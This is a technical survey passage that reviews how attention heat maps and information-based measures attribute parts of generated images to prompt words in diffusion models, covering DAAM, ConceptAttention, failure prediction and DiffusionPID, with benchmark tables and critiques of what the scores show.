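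### Tests of DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2.0

Tang and colleagues generated 200 images for their 2022 comparison with hand-drawn outlines. They made 100 from captions in COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs, and 100 from captions with randomly swapped nouns. Two annotators drew the outlines. The table gives mIoU out of 100 for the 80 object classes that COCO labels and for all countable nouns in the prompts.

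| Method | COCO captions, 80 classes | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask covering the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 |
| STEGO (trained without outlines) | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| CLIPSeg (trained on outlines, accepts any word) | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| Mask2Former (trained on the 80 classes) | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 |

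DAAM did far better than a mask of the whole image and lost only four points on the 80 classes when the captions were nonsensical. Mask2Former fell behind on the full set of nouns because it can only recognise its 80 classes. CLIPSeg, which uses the finished image and a word but no information from inside the generator, beat DAAM in every column.

A later retest on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how much the score depends on the prompt. In *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024) measured 66.2 for DAAM on 600 images from prompts such as "A photograph of a cat", but only 48.4 on images from 1,100 fuller captions. Scores also varied widely by class, from 83.0 for cats to 22.7 for people, so the average is a poor guide for auditing pictures of people.

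Outlines can only test words for visible objects, so Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate the maps. They sampled 2,800 word-prompt pairs, 200 for each of 14 parts of speech. Each pair was judged by three of the fifty raters on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". Nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives scored about "good", while numerals and adverbs scored closer to "fair". Raters judged at least 80% of the maps in each of these six groups "fair" or better.

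Tang and colleagues removed every pair that any of its three raters found too abstract, which eliminated the other parts of speech. The raters also saw only one map at a time. A rater may approve of a map that highlights a runner's legs for "quickly", but might have approved of the same map for "running". Tang and colleagues concede this. A stronger test would have mixed in maps that belonged to other words.

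### Adjectives that spread

DAAM's most useful results are about words whose heat maps cover unexpected parts of the image. Tang and colleagues compared the masks of grammatically linked words in 1,000 prompts. On average, an adjective's mask covered 78% of its noun's mask, but 38% of the adjective's mask lay outside the noun's.

The size of this effect is hard to judge because the masks of unrelated words also overlap heavily. The mIoU was 51.1 for adjectives and their nouns, and 47.5 for unrelated words in the same prompt. Thresholding each map against its own maximum probably adds to the overlap, since even a word with little weight can get a large mask.

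To test whether the spread affects the image, Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then changed "rusty" to other adjectives while keeping all the attention tables from the first run. With "metallic" the shed turned grey, and with "wooden" it turned to wood. Similarly, when a ball rolling down a hill was "spiky", the hill had blades of grass, and when the ball was "smooth", the ground was flatter.

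Because the tables were copied, "metallic" and "wooden" had to use the broad map that the model had computed for "rusty". The experiment therefore shows that broad weights can carry an adjective's effect into the background, but not how widely "metallic" would have spread with its own map. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the adjective's column, because changing "rusty" to "wooden" in CLIP also changes the vectors for "shovel", "shed" and the end token.

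Intervening on the adjective alone gives better evidence. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues, 2024) addresses errors such as the prompt "a golden ingot and fish" producing a goldfish. Its method generates the image twice. The first run records where each noun receives attention. The second sets an adjective's match scores to minus infinity wherever its noun's scaled weight was below a threshold, so that softmax gives the adjective no weight there. This reduced the leakage and attached attributes to the right objects more often, so some of the spread does pass through the adjective's own weights.

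Conversely, an adjective can move its noun's map to the wrong object. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, used Stable Diffusion 2 to score captions for existing images. They added noise to an image and measured how well the denoiser predicted that noise under each caption. For a picture of a carrot and an eggplant, the map for "carrot" marked the carrot when the caption contained "an orange carrot", but moved to the eggplant when it contained "a purple carrot".

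Fathi and colleagues attribute this to the cross-attention mechanism because it also occurred in images with unnatural colours. Leakage in the text encoder, of the kind that turned "pool" into a billiard table, could explain it equally well. A user who sees the word "carrot" highlight an eggplant might think the denoiser confused the two vegetables, although the map followed the colour.

### Similar objects

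Tang and colleagues also wrote 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". About half the pairs named two things of the same kind, such as two wild animals or two vehicles. Both objects appeared in 52% of the images for similar pairs and in 61% for dissimilar ones. The masks of the two words overlapped more for similar pairs, with an mIoU of 46.7, compared with 22.9 for dissimilar pairs.

Images were less likely to contain both objects when the two masks overlapped heavily. With an overlap of at most 0.4, both objects appeared in 72% to 78% of images, depending on whether the pair was similar. With an overlap of 0.6 or more, both appeared in only 10% to 36%. Overlap is therefore a useful warning sign, but it is unclear whether it causes the failure or results from it. If the model draws only a giraffe, the heat map for "zebra" may also cover the giraffe because the image contains no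 zebra. A map summed over the whole run cannot show whether the overlap came before or after the failure.

### What the sum over heads hides

Different heads respond to different kinds of content. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) scored each of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 128 heads for 34 concepts, such as animals, materials and geometric patterns. As the model generated 2,100 images, they recorded at every step which concept's words drew the most attention in each head. A head's score for a concept was the number of times that concept ranked first.

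They then tested the scores by multiplying the prompt words' weights by −2 in one head after another. A copper object lost its copper look after they changed the 11 heads with the highest scores for "material", but when they started from the lowest scores, it kept that look until they had changed 71. The same pattern appeared for other concepts and in SDXL. Weights are never negative in normal operation, so these counts don't measure how many heads the model needs. The difference between the two orders is still good evidence that heads have different roles.

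This suggests refining DAAM by averaging only the relevant heads. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 animal pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. At τ = 0.4, the 30 heads with the highest scores for "animals" reached an mIoU of 0.777, compared with 0.754 for all heads and 0.617 for the 30 lowest-scoring heads.

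The improvement over DAAM is fragile. The score was 0.700 with 20 selected heads and 0.741 with 40, both worse than using every head. The researchers chose 30 as the number of heads using the same 100 pictures they used for the comparison. Their reference outlines came from another model, Grounded-SAM, and all the prompts had the form "photo of a monkey".

Head selection looks more promising for diagnosis. The prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk" produced both a live mouse and a computer mouse. DAAM's summed map for "mouse" highlighted both, while the heads for animals highlighted only the animal and the heads for electronics only the device. Selecting heads therefore separated two meanings that the sum had merged. This is a single example, though, and someone has to suspect the second meaning before choosing the heads.

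### What the sum over steps hides

Several results suggest that the early steps matter most. Yi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 hardly needs the text in later steps, and that word maps take on a recognisable shape within the first ten of 50 steps. *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) reports that skipping cross-attention in Stable Diffusion 2.1 did not affect the final image after ten steps, but clearly changed it at the start. Trusca and colleagues' method kept more than 99% of its accuracy when its first run stopped after a tenth of the steps.

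Yet both Tang and colleagues and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues got the best outlines by summing over all steps. The two sets of findings are compatible because the object already exists late in the process, so the patches on it match its word closely and produce a sharp map, even if removing the weights then would change nothing. Anyone who tunes a map for mIoU will therefore tend to include steps in which the word has little effect on the picture.

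The early steps also show how an object gets left out of the image. In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) collected 300 prompts in which one concept usually crowds out another. For example, "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" produces a castle but rarely a coaster. At the first denoising step, the dominant word already received the most attention in three low-resolution layers for 253 of the 300 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but for only 162 in version 2.1.

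Some losing words start strongly and then fade. In "The Colosseum Rome Italy Carry-all Pouch", the word "pouch" received a lot of attention in the middle of the network at the first step. The area where it was the top word shrank quickly over the next ten steps, and no pouch appeared in the image. A map summed over all steps would look the same whether a word had faded or had been weak throughout.

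The maps do not show why one concept dominates another. Jeong and Lee trained Stable Diffusion on new concepts, varying how similar the images of each concept were, and dominance tended to increase as the images became more alike. A landmark can suppress an everyday object because it looks the same in every training photograph.

Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, built a display that keeps the steps apart. They ran 60 prompts with 16 seeds each in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and saved DAAM's maps by step, layer and head. The user moves a slider through the 30 steps and sees four kinds of information:

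- how concentrated a word's map is
- how much the map changed since the previous step
- where the maps of two words overlap, taking the smaller of the two values at each point
- where one word exceeds the other, taking the difference

For the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", the heat map for "apple" ends up on the fruit, and the heat map for "table" covers the surface below it. The timeline shows large changes in the early steps and small ones near the end.

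Their measure of concentration is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each patch's share of the word's total weight. High entropy means a spread-out map. In the two-patch example, "red" has shares of one third and two thirds, which give an entropy of 0.64, and "umbrella" has shares of six sevenths and one seventh, which give 0.41. If both weights for "umbrella" shrank a hundredfold, the shares and the entropy would stay the same. Entropy alone would not reveal that a word had faded evenly across the image, so the display should also plot each word's total weight.

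Eight people tried the display in a pilot study and mostly found it useful. Xiao and Legrady warn that users may mistake the maps for proof of causation, and they describe the four phases on their timeline as a convention of the interface. The display combines attention heads and layers into one map per step, so it would not separate the two meanings of "mouse".

The importance of early steps may extend to newer models. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces how features inside a diffusion transformer contribute to one another, rather than measuring attention. Over 20 targets, the text side's average share of the traced graph fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the fourth, while the image side's share rose to 94.6%. In a model with so few steps, even two or three steps can span very different stages.

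### Sharper outlines from words outside the prompt

The largest gains in mIoU came from changing the word used to compute the map. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues save the image queries during generation and later combine them with keys from a second text that the model did not use to generate the image. For an image of "monkey with hat walking", they can compute a map for "mouth". If the second text is identical to the prompt, the result is the same as DAAM's.

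They also replaced the ordinary word for each object class with an optimised vector. They adjusted each vector until its map matched a hand-drawn outline on one generated image, which took less than a minute. With these vectors, DAAM's score rose from 66.2 to 79.7 on the simple prompts and from 48.4 to 66.1 on the fuller captions. For people, it rose from 22.7 to 56.9.

This refinement works well for finding objects. It improved every attention-based method tested, and the test images were different from those used for optimisation. But it takes the method further from attribution, because the optimised vector for "person" played no part in generating the picture.

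The best choice of layers also depends on the test. Tang and colleagues concluded that every layer resolution helped. In the retest on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which added steps to clean up the masks, the 16 by 16 layers alone scored 71.5 on the simple prompts, against 70.4 for all layers together. On the fuller captions, the 16 by 16 layers scored 57.0 and all layers together scored 58.2, while leaving out only the 32 by 32 layers gave the best result, 60.3. On the simple prompts, the optimised vectors did best with all layers included.

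All these scores measure how well maps match outlines, and they rose by as much as 34 points while the picture stayed the same. A higher mIoU is therefore no evidence that a map better explains what the prompt did. The same applies to concept maps for diffusion transformers, which Helbling and colleagues compared with DAAM on this kind of test.

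## Concept heat maps in diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer updates its text vectors in every block, which *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) describes as a clear difference from U-Nets. By the twelfth layer, the vector for "umbrella" has been mixed with the image and the other tokens eleven times. A word outside the prompt has no twelfth-layer vector, so the method Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used to make a map for "mouth" does not work here. Adding the word to the prompt would produce a vector, but Helbling and colleagues point out that it would also change the picture.

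### Raw maps from joint attention

Words in the prompt do have attention weights, but the weights are harder to interpret than in a U-Net. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium uses 4,096 image patches and 333 text tokens. Each head's attention table is therefore 4,429 by 4,429, and only about 7% of its cells show patches attending to text. FLUX.1 puts the text before the image instead of after it, so software written for one model would extract the wrong cells from the other.

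The text-to-image block shows which patches each token takes information from. Like the image-to-text block, it can produce a bright spot on the umbrella, but here information flows from the picture into the word's vector, which is the wrong direction for crediting the word. Helbling and colleagues' formula for raw cross-attention maps, softmax(qₚ kₓᵀ), uses this text-to-image direction.

*Seg4Diff* examines the image-to-text block in Stable Diffusion 3, using 50 prompts. In the ninth layer, the text's value vectors were especially large compared with the image's. Blurring the image-to-text weights in such layers produced pictures that no longer matched the prompt, while blurring them in other layers made little difference. This intervention gives better evidence that these layers carry the prompt into the image than a sharp outline in a heat map does. However, it covers the whole block,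 so it does not isolate the effect of one word's column.

The ninth layer also gave the best outlines. On photographs from PascalVOC, a public dataset with 20 labelled object classes, averaging its heads gave an mIoU of 89.2. The corresponding scores were 86.1 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 83.1 in FLUX.1 [dev]. The prompt listed only the classes present in each photograph, which made the task easier. Single heads often covered only part of an object, such as a bear's ears or legs.

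### How ConceptAttention works

Helbling and colleagues designed ConceptAttention to draw maps for words outside the prompt without changing the picture. It needs no training and works as follows:

1. The user lists some concepts, each a single token, such as "umbrella", "sky" and "sand". The T5 encoder turns each one into a starting vector.
2. At every joint-attention layer, the model's existing matrices for prompt tokens turn the concept vectors into queries, keys and values.
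3. The concepts attend to the image patches and to each other. The patches and prompt tokens attend only to each other, exactly as in an ordinary run.
4. The layer updates the concept vectors with the same operations it applies to the prompt, so that they fit the next layer.
5. The method compares each patch's attention output with each concept's attention output, and averages the resulting maps over the chosen layers.

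With c for concepts and x for image patches, the attention in step 3 is

o_c = softmax(q_c k_xcᵀ) v_xc

where k_xc and v_xc contain the keys and values of the patches and the concepts joined end to end. The image outputs oₓ come from the model's usual joint attention, which leaves the concepts out. The update in step 4 is

c ← c + α₁ P o_c

c ← c + α₂ MLP((1 + γ) norm(c) + β)

P is a learned matrix, MLP is a small network inside the layer, and norm rescales the vector. The layer computes α₁, α₂, γ and β from the step number and the pooled prompt vector. The map in step 5 is

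φ = softmax(oₓ o_cᵀ)

The product oₓ o_cᵀ has a row for each patch and a column for each concept. Softmax makes each row add up to 1, so increasing one concept's share of a patch reduces the total share left for the others.

An attention output is a weighted mix of value vectors, so it depends on both the attention weights and the content of those vectors. A patch matches "umbrella" when their attention outputs contain similar content. Much of that content may have come from other image patches, so a strong match does not mean that the patch received anything from a prompt word.

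### Results on photographs

Helbling and colleagues tested the method with FLUX.1 [schnell] on photographs with hand-drawn outlines. They encoded each photograph, added noise and passed it through the denoiser. For photographs with one main object, they assumed its class was known and listed it with fixed background concepts such as "grass" and "sky". The ImageNet-Segmentation test has 4,276 photographs, the single-class PascalVOC test has 930, and the multi-class PascalVOC test has 1,449. The table gives mIoU out of 100.

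| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, single class | PascalVOC, multi-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| DINO attention (uses no text) | 69.4 | 64.3 | not tested |
| DAAM, SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Raw cross-attention, FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| TextSpan, CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | not tested |

DINO, a vision model whose attention map doesn't depend on any word, came within two points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation. A method can do well on that test just by finding the main object. The multi-class test is more informative because a method has to distinguish between objects, and ConceptAttention's lead there was much larger.

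ConceptAttention's lead over DAAM on ImageNet-Segmentation may also depend on the set-up. In *AnchorDiff*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) measured 72.1 for DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2 and 72.0 for ConceptAttention on Stable Diffusion 3.5. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) got 65.7 for the same version of DAAM. Three groups have reported scores from 47.6 to 72.1 for DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2 on this benchmark. On single-class PascalVOC, Zhang and Zhang still found ConceptAttention ahead, by 71.6 to 63.3.

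### What the accuracy depends on

Helbling and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, again on ImageNet-Segmentation:

| Variant | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.0 |
| Attention outputs, without the final softmax | 65.0 |
| Cross-attention scores, with softmax | 59.9 |
| Cross-attention scores, without softmax | 49.9 |
| Value vectors, with softmax | 29.7 |
| Concepts attend only to the image | 62.0 |
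| Concepts attend only to each other | 34.9 |
| Concepts attend to neither | 35.7 |

Comparing outputs instead of attention scores added 11 points, and letting the concepts attend to each other added 9. Helbling and colleagues suggest that this second step pushes the concept vectors apart and so reduces overlap between maps.

Deeper layers gave better outlines, and combining all the layers beat any single one. The main experiments used the last 10 of FLUX's 18 layers that keep text and image in separate streams. The method ignores FLUX's other layers, which merge the two streams. Noise levels in the middle of the range worked best, so the researchers used timestep 500 out of 1,000. As with DAAM, the layers and steps that give the best outlines may not be the ones where the prompt has the most influence.

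### Where a concept is, not which word put it there

The test images were photographs, so no prompt word had caused the dog or the car in them. High scores therefore show that the denoiser's vectors contain good information about where a dog is, but not that the method finds what caused a dog to appear in a generated image.

ConceptAttention's maps also don't show causation, because the method is designed so that the concepts cannot affect the picture. Deleting "umbrella" from the prompt might remove the umbrella, but the concept map does not predict whether it would.

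The encoder processes each concept separately, so even a concept copied from the prompt lacks the context of the other prompt words. In the billiard-table example, the concept "pool" lacks whatever "table" added to "pool" in the prompt. Concepts are also restricted to a single token, so Helbling and colleagues shortened "Maltese dog" to "dog". T5 splits even the single word "pelican" into three tokens.

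Maps can also light up for things that are not in the picture. Bilgiç and colleagues asked several methods for maps of classes that were absent from the photographs. DAAM's masks for absent classes overlapped the real object with an mIoU of 59.5, compared with 65.7 for classes that were present. They explain this with the angle θ between the text vectors of a present class A and an absent class B:

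map(B) = cos θ · map(A) + remainder

The formula holds if the map depends linearly on the text vector. The average cosine across all pairs of 1,000 ImageNet class names was 0.59, so a map for an absent class can contain much of the map for the object present. Removing the shared component from the text vectors barely helped DAAM, whose score for absent classes fell only to 59.0. Bilgiç and colleagues did not test ConceptAttention, but its dot product is linear in the concept's output vector, so similar leakage is likely before the softmax.

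Zhang and Zhang tested this on 1,272 pictures of similar objects, such as apples and tomatoes. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, 26% of ConceptAttention's response to the labelled objects fell on the wrong ones, compared with 44% for DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2. Their own method reduced this to 12%. It keeps only the brightest point of a concept's attention map and spreads outwards from there to patches that the model treats as similar. That point was on the right object 90% of the time. The better outline comes almost entirely from the relations between patches.

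### How the list of concepts changes the map

Because the concepts compete, each concept's map also depends on the other concepts in the list. Suppose the dot products for a patch in the umbrella's canopy are 3 for "umbrella", 1 for "sky" and 0 for "sand". The table shows the values after softmax for three lists, assuming the dot products don't change with the list.

| List | "umbrella" | "parasol" | "sky" | "sand" |
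|---|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella, sky, sand | 0.84 | – | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| umbrella, parasol (2.8), sky, sand | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| sky, sand | – | – | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Adding a near-synonym cuts the value for "umbrella" from 0.84 to 0.50. Without either word, the heat map marks the canopy as sky. In the real method, the dot products would also change because the concepts attend to each other.

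When Zhang and Zhang removed the background concepts and listed only the target, ConceptAttention's mIoU on Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 72.0 to 55.2. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, tested the opposite case with FLUX.1 [schnell] by listing all the PascalVOC classes at once. ConceptAttention scored 64.5 on images with one class and 47.6 on images with several.

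Their remedy uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among players, which here are the concepts. They average a concept's contribution over every possible selection of the others. This raised the two scores to 76.8 and 55.3 and needed only one pass through the model, since the calculation reuses stored vectors. The same calculation can show how much "sky" changes the map for "umbrella". A concept map should therefore be stored with its full list of concepts, and an auditor should check whether the finding holds with a different list.

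### When an auditor would want a concept map

A concept map can help an auditor find where the model represents something the prompt doesn't mention. For "a doctor talking to a patient", the auditor could list "man" and "woman" as concepts and see which figure matches each. Other useful concepts might be a weapon, a logo or a child. For a related task, *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) analyzes joint attention to detect and suppress risky content in diffusion transformers.

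The softmax map alone cannot show that a concept is present, because each patch divides its full weight among the listed concepts even if none of them fits. An auditor would need to run the method on pictures with and without the concept and set a threshold for the scores before softmax. An ordinary image detector can do the same job once the picture is finished, and it also works on pictures from closed models. Concept maps are more useful during generation, when there is no clear picture to inspect, or for studying how the model represents an ambiguous figure.

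The tests of ConceptAttention and its successors described here used models released in 2024, namely FLUX.1 and the Stable Diffusion 3 family. *MMDiff* (2026) reuses ConceptAttention to obtain extra outputs from diffusion transformers. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 use chat templates, so researchers applying ConceptAttention to them would have to choose whether to encode each concept with the template, and test how that choice affects the heat map.

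### Early attention as a warning of failure

Attention maps can be useful if they predict which pictures will go wrong, even if they don't explain anything. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a picture's quality from its early attention maps. In one FLUX example, the model left out the building blocks the prompt asked for, and the map for those words was already diffuse at step 5 of 25. Attention often gathered in one region when a picture had too few objects, and tended to break up into several weak spots when it had too many.

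The network receives maps from ten blocks of the denoiser, together with the step number, and predicts the finished picture's ImageReward, an automatic score that estimates human preference. Cui and colleagues trained it on pictures from 15,000 captions and tested it on 5,000 others. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

| Step, out of 25 | SDXL | FLUX.1 [dev] | Qwen-Image |
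|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

At step 5 in FLUX, the network ranked an above-median picture over a below-median one about 88% of the time. However, a below-median picture has not necessarily failed, and the researchers chose test pictures with a wide spread of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. In a user study, the predictions agreed with people's preferences 74% of the time.

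Some of the accuracy probably comes from recognising difficult prompts, because the correlation was already about 0.5 after one step, when the latent is still mostly noise. Choosing among ten seeds for the same prompt is a harder test because the prompt's difficulty stays constant. Choosing seeds with the network raised the average ImageReward from 0.71 to 0.82 in SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 in FLUX.

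The method is fast enough for routine use. Generating a full FLUX picture took 14.7 seconds, while a prediction took 0.05 seconds. Screening ten seeds and finishing the best one took 43 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for ten full pictures. An explainability layer could use the score to send doubtful pictures to a human reviewer, but it could not identify the word responsible, because the network gives one score for the whole picture. Cui and colleagues did not alter the maps they observed, so a diffuse map may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

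### Video models

In video, a word's map also has to follow an object over time. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) examines maps from Wan, an open video model. The map for "cat" followed the cat, but when the cat played with a ball, the maps for "cat" and "ball" overlapped heavily. The map for "kiss" spread over the area where the people met. At step 2 of 15, the maps already showed the composition, while the decoded video still looked like noise. These are individual examples without scores, but they resemble the results for still images.

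*MotionEnhancer* (2026) selects the attention heads and words most closely related to motion in CogVideoX-1.5, another open model. It uses their maps to train other models to understand movement. This training does not test whether the selected words caused the movement.

*Will It Render?* (2026) comes closer to what an audit needs. Its predictor uses attention maps to estimate whether a requested object will appear in a video, and has versions for LTX-2, Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX. The LTX-2 version has only about 37,000 parameters and uses maps from all 48 layers and 32 heads. It scores each frame of the compressed video separately, then averages those scores for the whole clip. An audit record should include the frame scores, because the average could still be high if the object vanishes near the end.

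## Measuring a word's effect on the denoising prediction

Some methods credit a word by its effect on the denoiser's output, the predicted noise, rather than by its attention weights, which are only an intermediate step towards that output. They either compare the denoiser's predictions for the same noisy latent with and without the word, or run the denoiser once and trace its prediction back to the word's vector.

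Guidance already compares the model's predictions with and without the whole prompt. Comparing the predictions for "a red umbrella on a beach" and "an umbrella on a beach" would isolate the effect of "red". Because the word is removed before the text encoder runs, the difference also includes its influence on other tokens' vectors, such as the end token's, which an attention map for "red" leaves out.

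### From noise predictions to information

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, turned this comparison into a measure of information. The pointwise mutual information between an image x and a prompt y is log p(x | y) − log p(x), which is how much more probable the image becomes once one knows the prompt. A diffusion model never outputs these probabilities, but its prediction errors determine them. The derivation has six steps:

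1. Take a finished image x, mix in random noise ε, and let the denoiser predict that noise. The number α sets the ratio of signal to noise (on a log scale), x_α is the noisy image, and ε̂(x_α) is the prediction.
2. Average the squared error over many draws of noise and add it up over all noise levels. For the best possible denoiser, −log p(x) = ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_α)‖² dα + constant. Images that are easy to recover from noise are therefore probable ones.
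3. Do the same with the prompt and subtract. The constant cancels, so log p(x | y) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ E[‖ε − ε̂(x_α)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_α | y)‖²] dα. The information is half the total drop in error that the prompt brings.
4. Write a for the prediction without the prompt and b for the one with it. By ordinary algebra, ‖ε − a‖² = ‖ε − b‖² + ‖b − a‖² + 2(ε − b)·(b − a). The best denoiser's remaining error, ε − b, has no correlation with anything one could compute from the noisy image and the prompt, because otherwise the denoiser could use that quantity to do better. The last term therefore averages to zero, and the drop in error becomes ‖a − b‖², the squared difference between the two predictions.
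5. A squared length is a sum over entries, so each cell of the latent gets its own share.
6. To isolate one word y, give both predictions the rest of the prompt, c.

The result is the conditional mutual information for cell j:

iⱼ(x; y | c) = ½ ∫ E[(ε̂(x_α | c) − ε̂(x_α | y, c))ⱼ²] dα

Kong and colleagues computed it with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and enlarged the resulting grid to the size of the image.

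Step 4 holds on average over the images that go with a prompt, but the two versions can disagree for a single image. Suppose the true noise in one cell is 1.0 and the denoiser predicts 0.4 without the word. If it predicts 0.7 with the word, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, a drop of 0.27. If it predicts 0.1 instead, the squared error rises to 0.81, a drop of −0.45. The squared difference between the predictions is 0.09 in both cases. A map of squared differences is less noisy and never negative, but it is as bright where the word made the prediction worse as where the word improved it. Kong and colleagues used squared differences for their heat maps and the drop in error for the totals printed on them, some of which are negative.

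The derivation also assumes a perfect denoiser. A trained network only approximates one, and since the formula in step 3 subtracts one error from another, the estimate could be too high or too low. A user could compare the averages of the two versions over many images, which should agree if the assumption holds.

The calculation adds fresh noise to a finished image instead of replaying the run that produced it, so it works on photographs as well as generated images and doesn't need the original seed. But it measures how strongly the model associates a word with an image, which may differ from the word's effect during a particular generation. The formula also leaves out guidance.

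### What the information maps show

A word's measured effect depends on the context. For a picture of a turboprop aircraft, Kong and colleagues found a clear map for the word "airplane" when they measured it alone, but an almost empty one when they measured it given a caption that contained "turboprop". The rest of the caption already implied an aeroplane. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a word is irrelevant to the picture. Two words with overlapping meanings can both score close to zero even if deleting both would greatly change the prediction.

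Over whole images, the scores with and without context had a correlation of 0.89 for nouns but only 0.17 for other words, such as verbs, adverbs and prepositions. Most of the scores for those other words were nearly zero when the context was given. An auditor who wants a map for "quickly" would therefore usually have to measure the word alone, which doesn't show the effect of adding it to the sentence.

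The maps outline objects no better than attention does. On 6,927 pairs of photographs and captions, conditional information reached an mIoU of 33.2, compared with 34.9 for DAAM and 14.9 for a mask of the whole image. Information tends to concentrate on distinctive details, such as an elephant's tusks, and can fall outside the object, for instance on an aeroplane's vapour trail. Collecting DAAM's attention maps with the information method's noise schedule raised its score to 42.7. Kong and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score on the same data, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

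They also used the whole-prompt score to choose the right caption for a photograph from two captions with swapped words. For relations between objects, accuracy was 69.1%, while an earlier method based on denoising error alone scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. Accuracy was 84.1% for "wearing" and 78.9% for "sitting on", but only 51.2% for "to the left of" and 49.3% for "to the right of". One possible reason is that an odd sentence such as "a chair sitting on a boy" changes the denoiser's predictions less than a natural one does, regardless of the picture. A left-right swap gives two equally natural sentences. A score based on squared differences measures how much a caption affects the predictions, which is only indirectly related to whether the caption is true.

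### Information and attention when a word disappears

Kong and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts how much an image changes when a word is deleted from its caption. They used 100 captioned photographs, ten from each of ten object categories. With a deterministic solver, they converted each photograph into noise under its full caption, then generated an image from that noise with one word missing from the caption. Using the full caption in both steps almost always recovers the original photograph, so any change comes mainly from the deletion. They measured the change as the L2 distance between the two images and correlated it with each method's score.

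| Correlation with the change in the image | Conditional information | Attention (DAAM) |
|---|---|---|
| Per image | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Per pixel | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Information did better on both measures, but neither method predicts the change well. Based on the squared correlations, information accounts for about 12% of the variation between images and attention for about 6%. The gap between the per-image correlations of 0.34 and 0.24 could also be due to chance. Kong and colleagues give a margin of about 0.01 for these figures, but the usual formula for a correlation over 100 images gives a standard error of about 0.09.

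In one example, a picture of a woman in a hospital, the attention map for "bed" highlighted the bed, yet deleting the word from the prompt left the bed in the image. The conditional information for "bed" was correctly low, because the hospital already implied a bed. In an audit, the attention map alone would have been misleading about the word's effect.

High scores were less reliable. When a deletion changed only one area, both maps matched the change well. In one such case, the pixel correlations were 0.73 for the information map and 0.77 for the attention map. In another case, the deletion changed the whole image, and the correlations were 0.25 and −0.21. The measure compares predictions made on the same noisy image, but in a real run a small difference at the first step alters the input to every later step. So although a low score is fairly good evidence that deleting the word will change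 the image little, a high score doesn't show where the change will appear.

### Splitting the information of two words

Conditional information cannot show why a word scored low, or what two words contribute only in combination. Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, address this with partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two words y₁ and y₂ carry about an image into four parts:

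i(y₁, y₂; x) = r + u₁ + u₂ + s

The redundant part r is what both words provide. The unique parts u₁ and u₂ are what each word provides that the other doesn't, and the synergy s is what they provide only together. In "baseball bat", the sports scene is redundant because both words suggest it. The stitching on a ball might be unique to "baseball". The wooden club is synergy, because "bat" alone could mean an animal and only the two words together specify the club.

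The denoiser supplies three numbers, namely the information in each word alone and in both together. Suppose "baseball" carries 1.2 units, "bat" 0.8 and the pair 2.5. Three numbers cannot fix four parts, so someone has to choose how to calculate the redundancy. If it is 0.6, the rest follows:

- unique to "baseball": 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6
- unique to "bat": 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2
- synergy: 2.5 − 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1

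DiffusionPID calculates redundancy from how surprising each word is before and after seeing the image:

r = min[−log p(yᵢ)] − min[−log p(yᵢ | x)]

Each minimum is over the two words. The probability p(yᵢ) comes from BERT, a language model that fills in masked words. p(yᵢ | x) combines that probability with the denoiser's estimate of the word's information. The map therefore also depends on BERT, which had no part in generating the picture.

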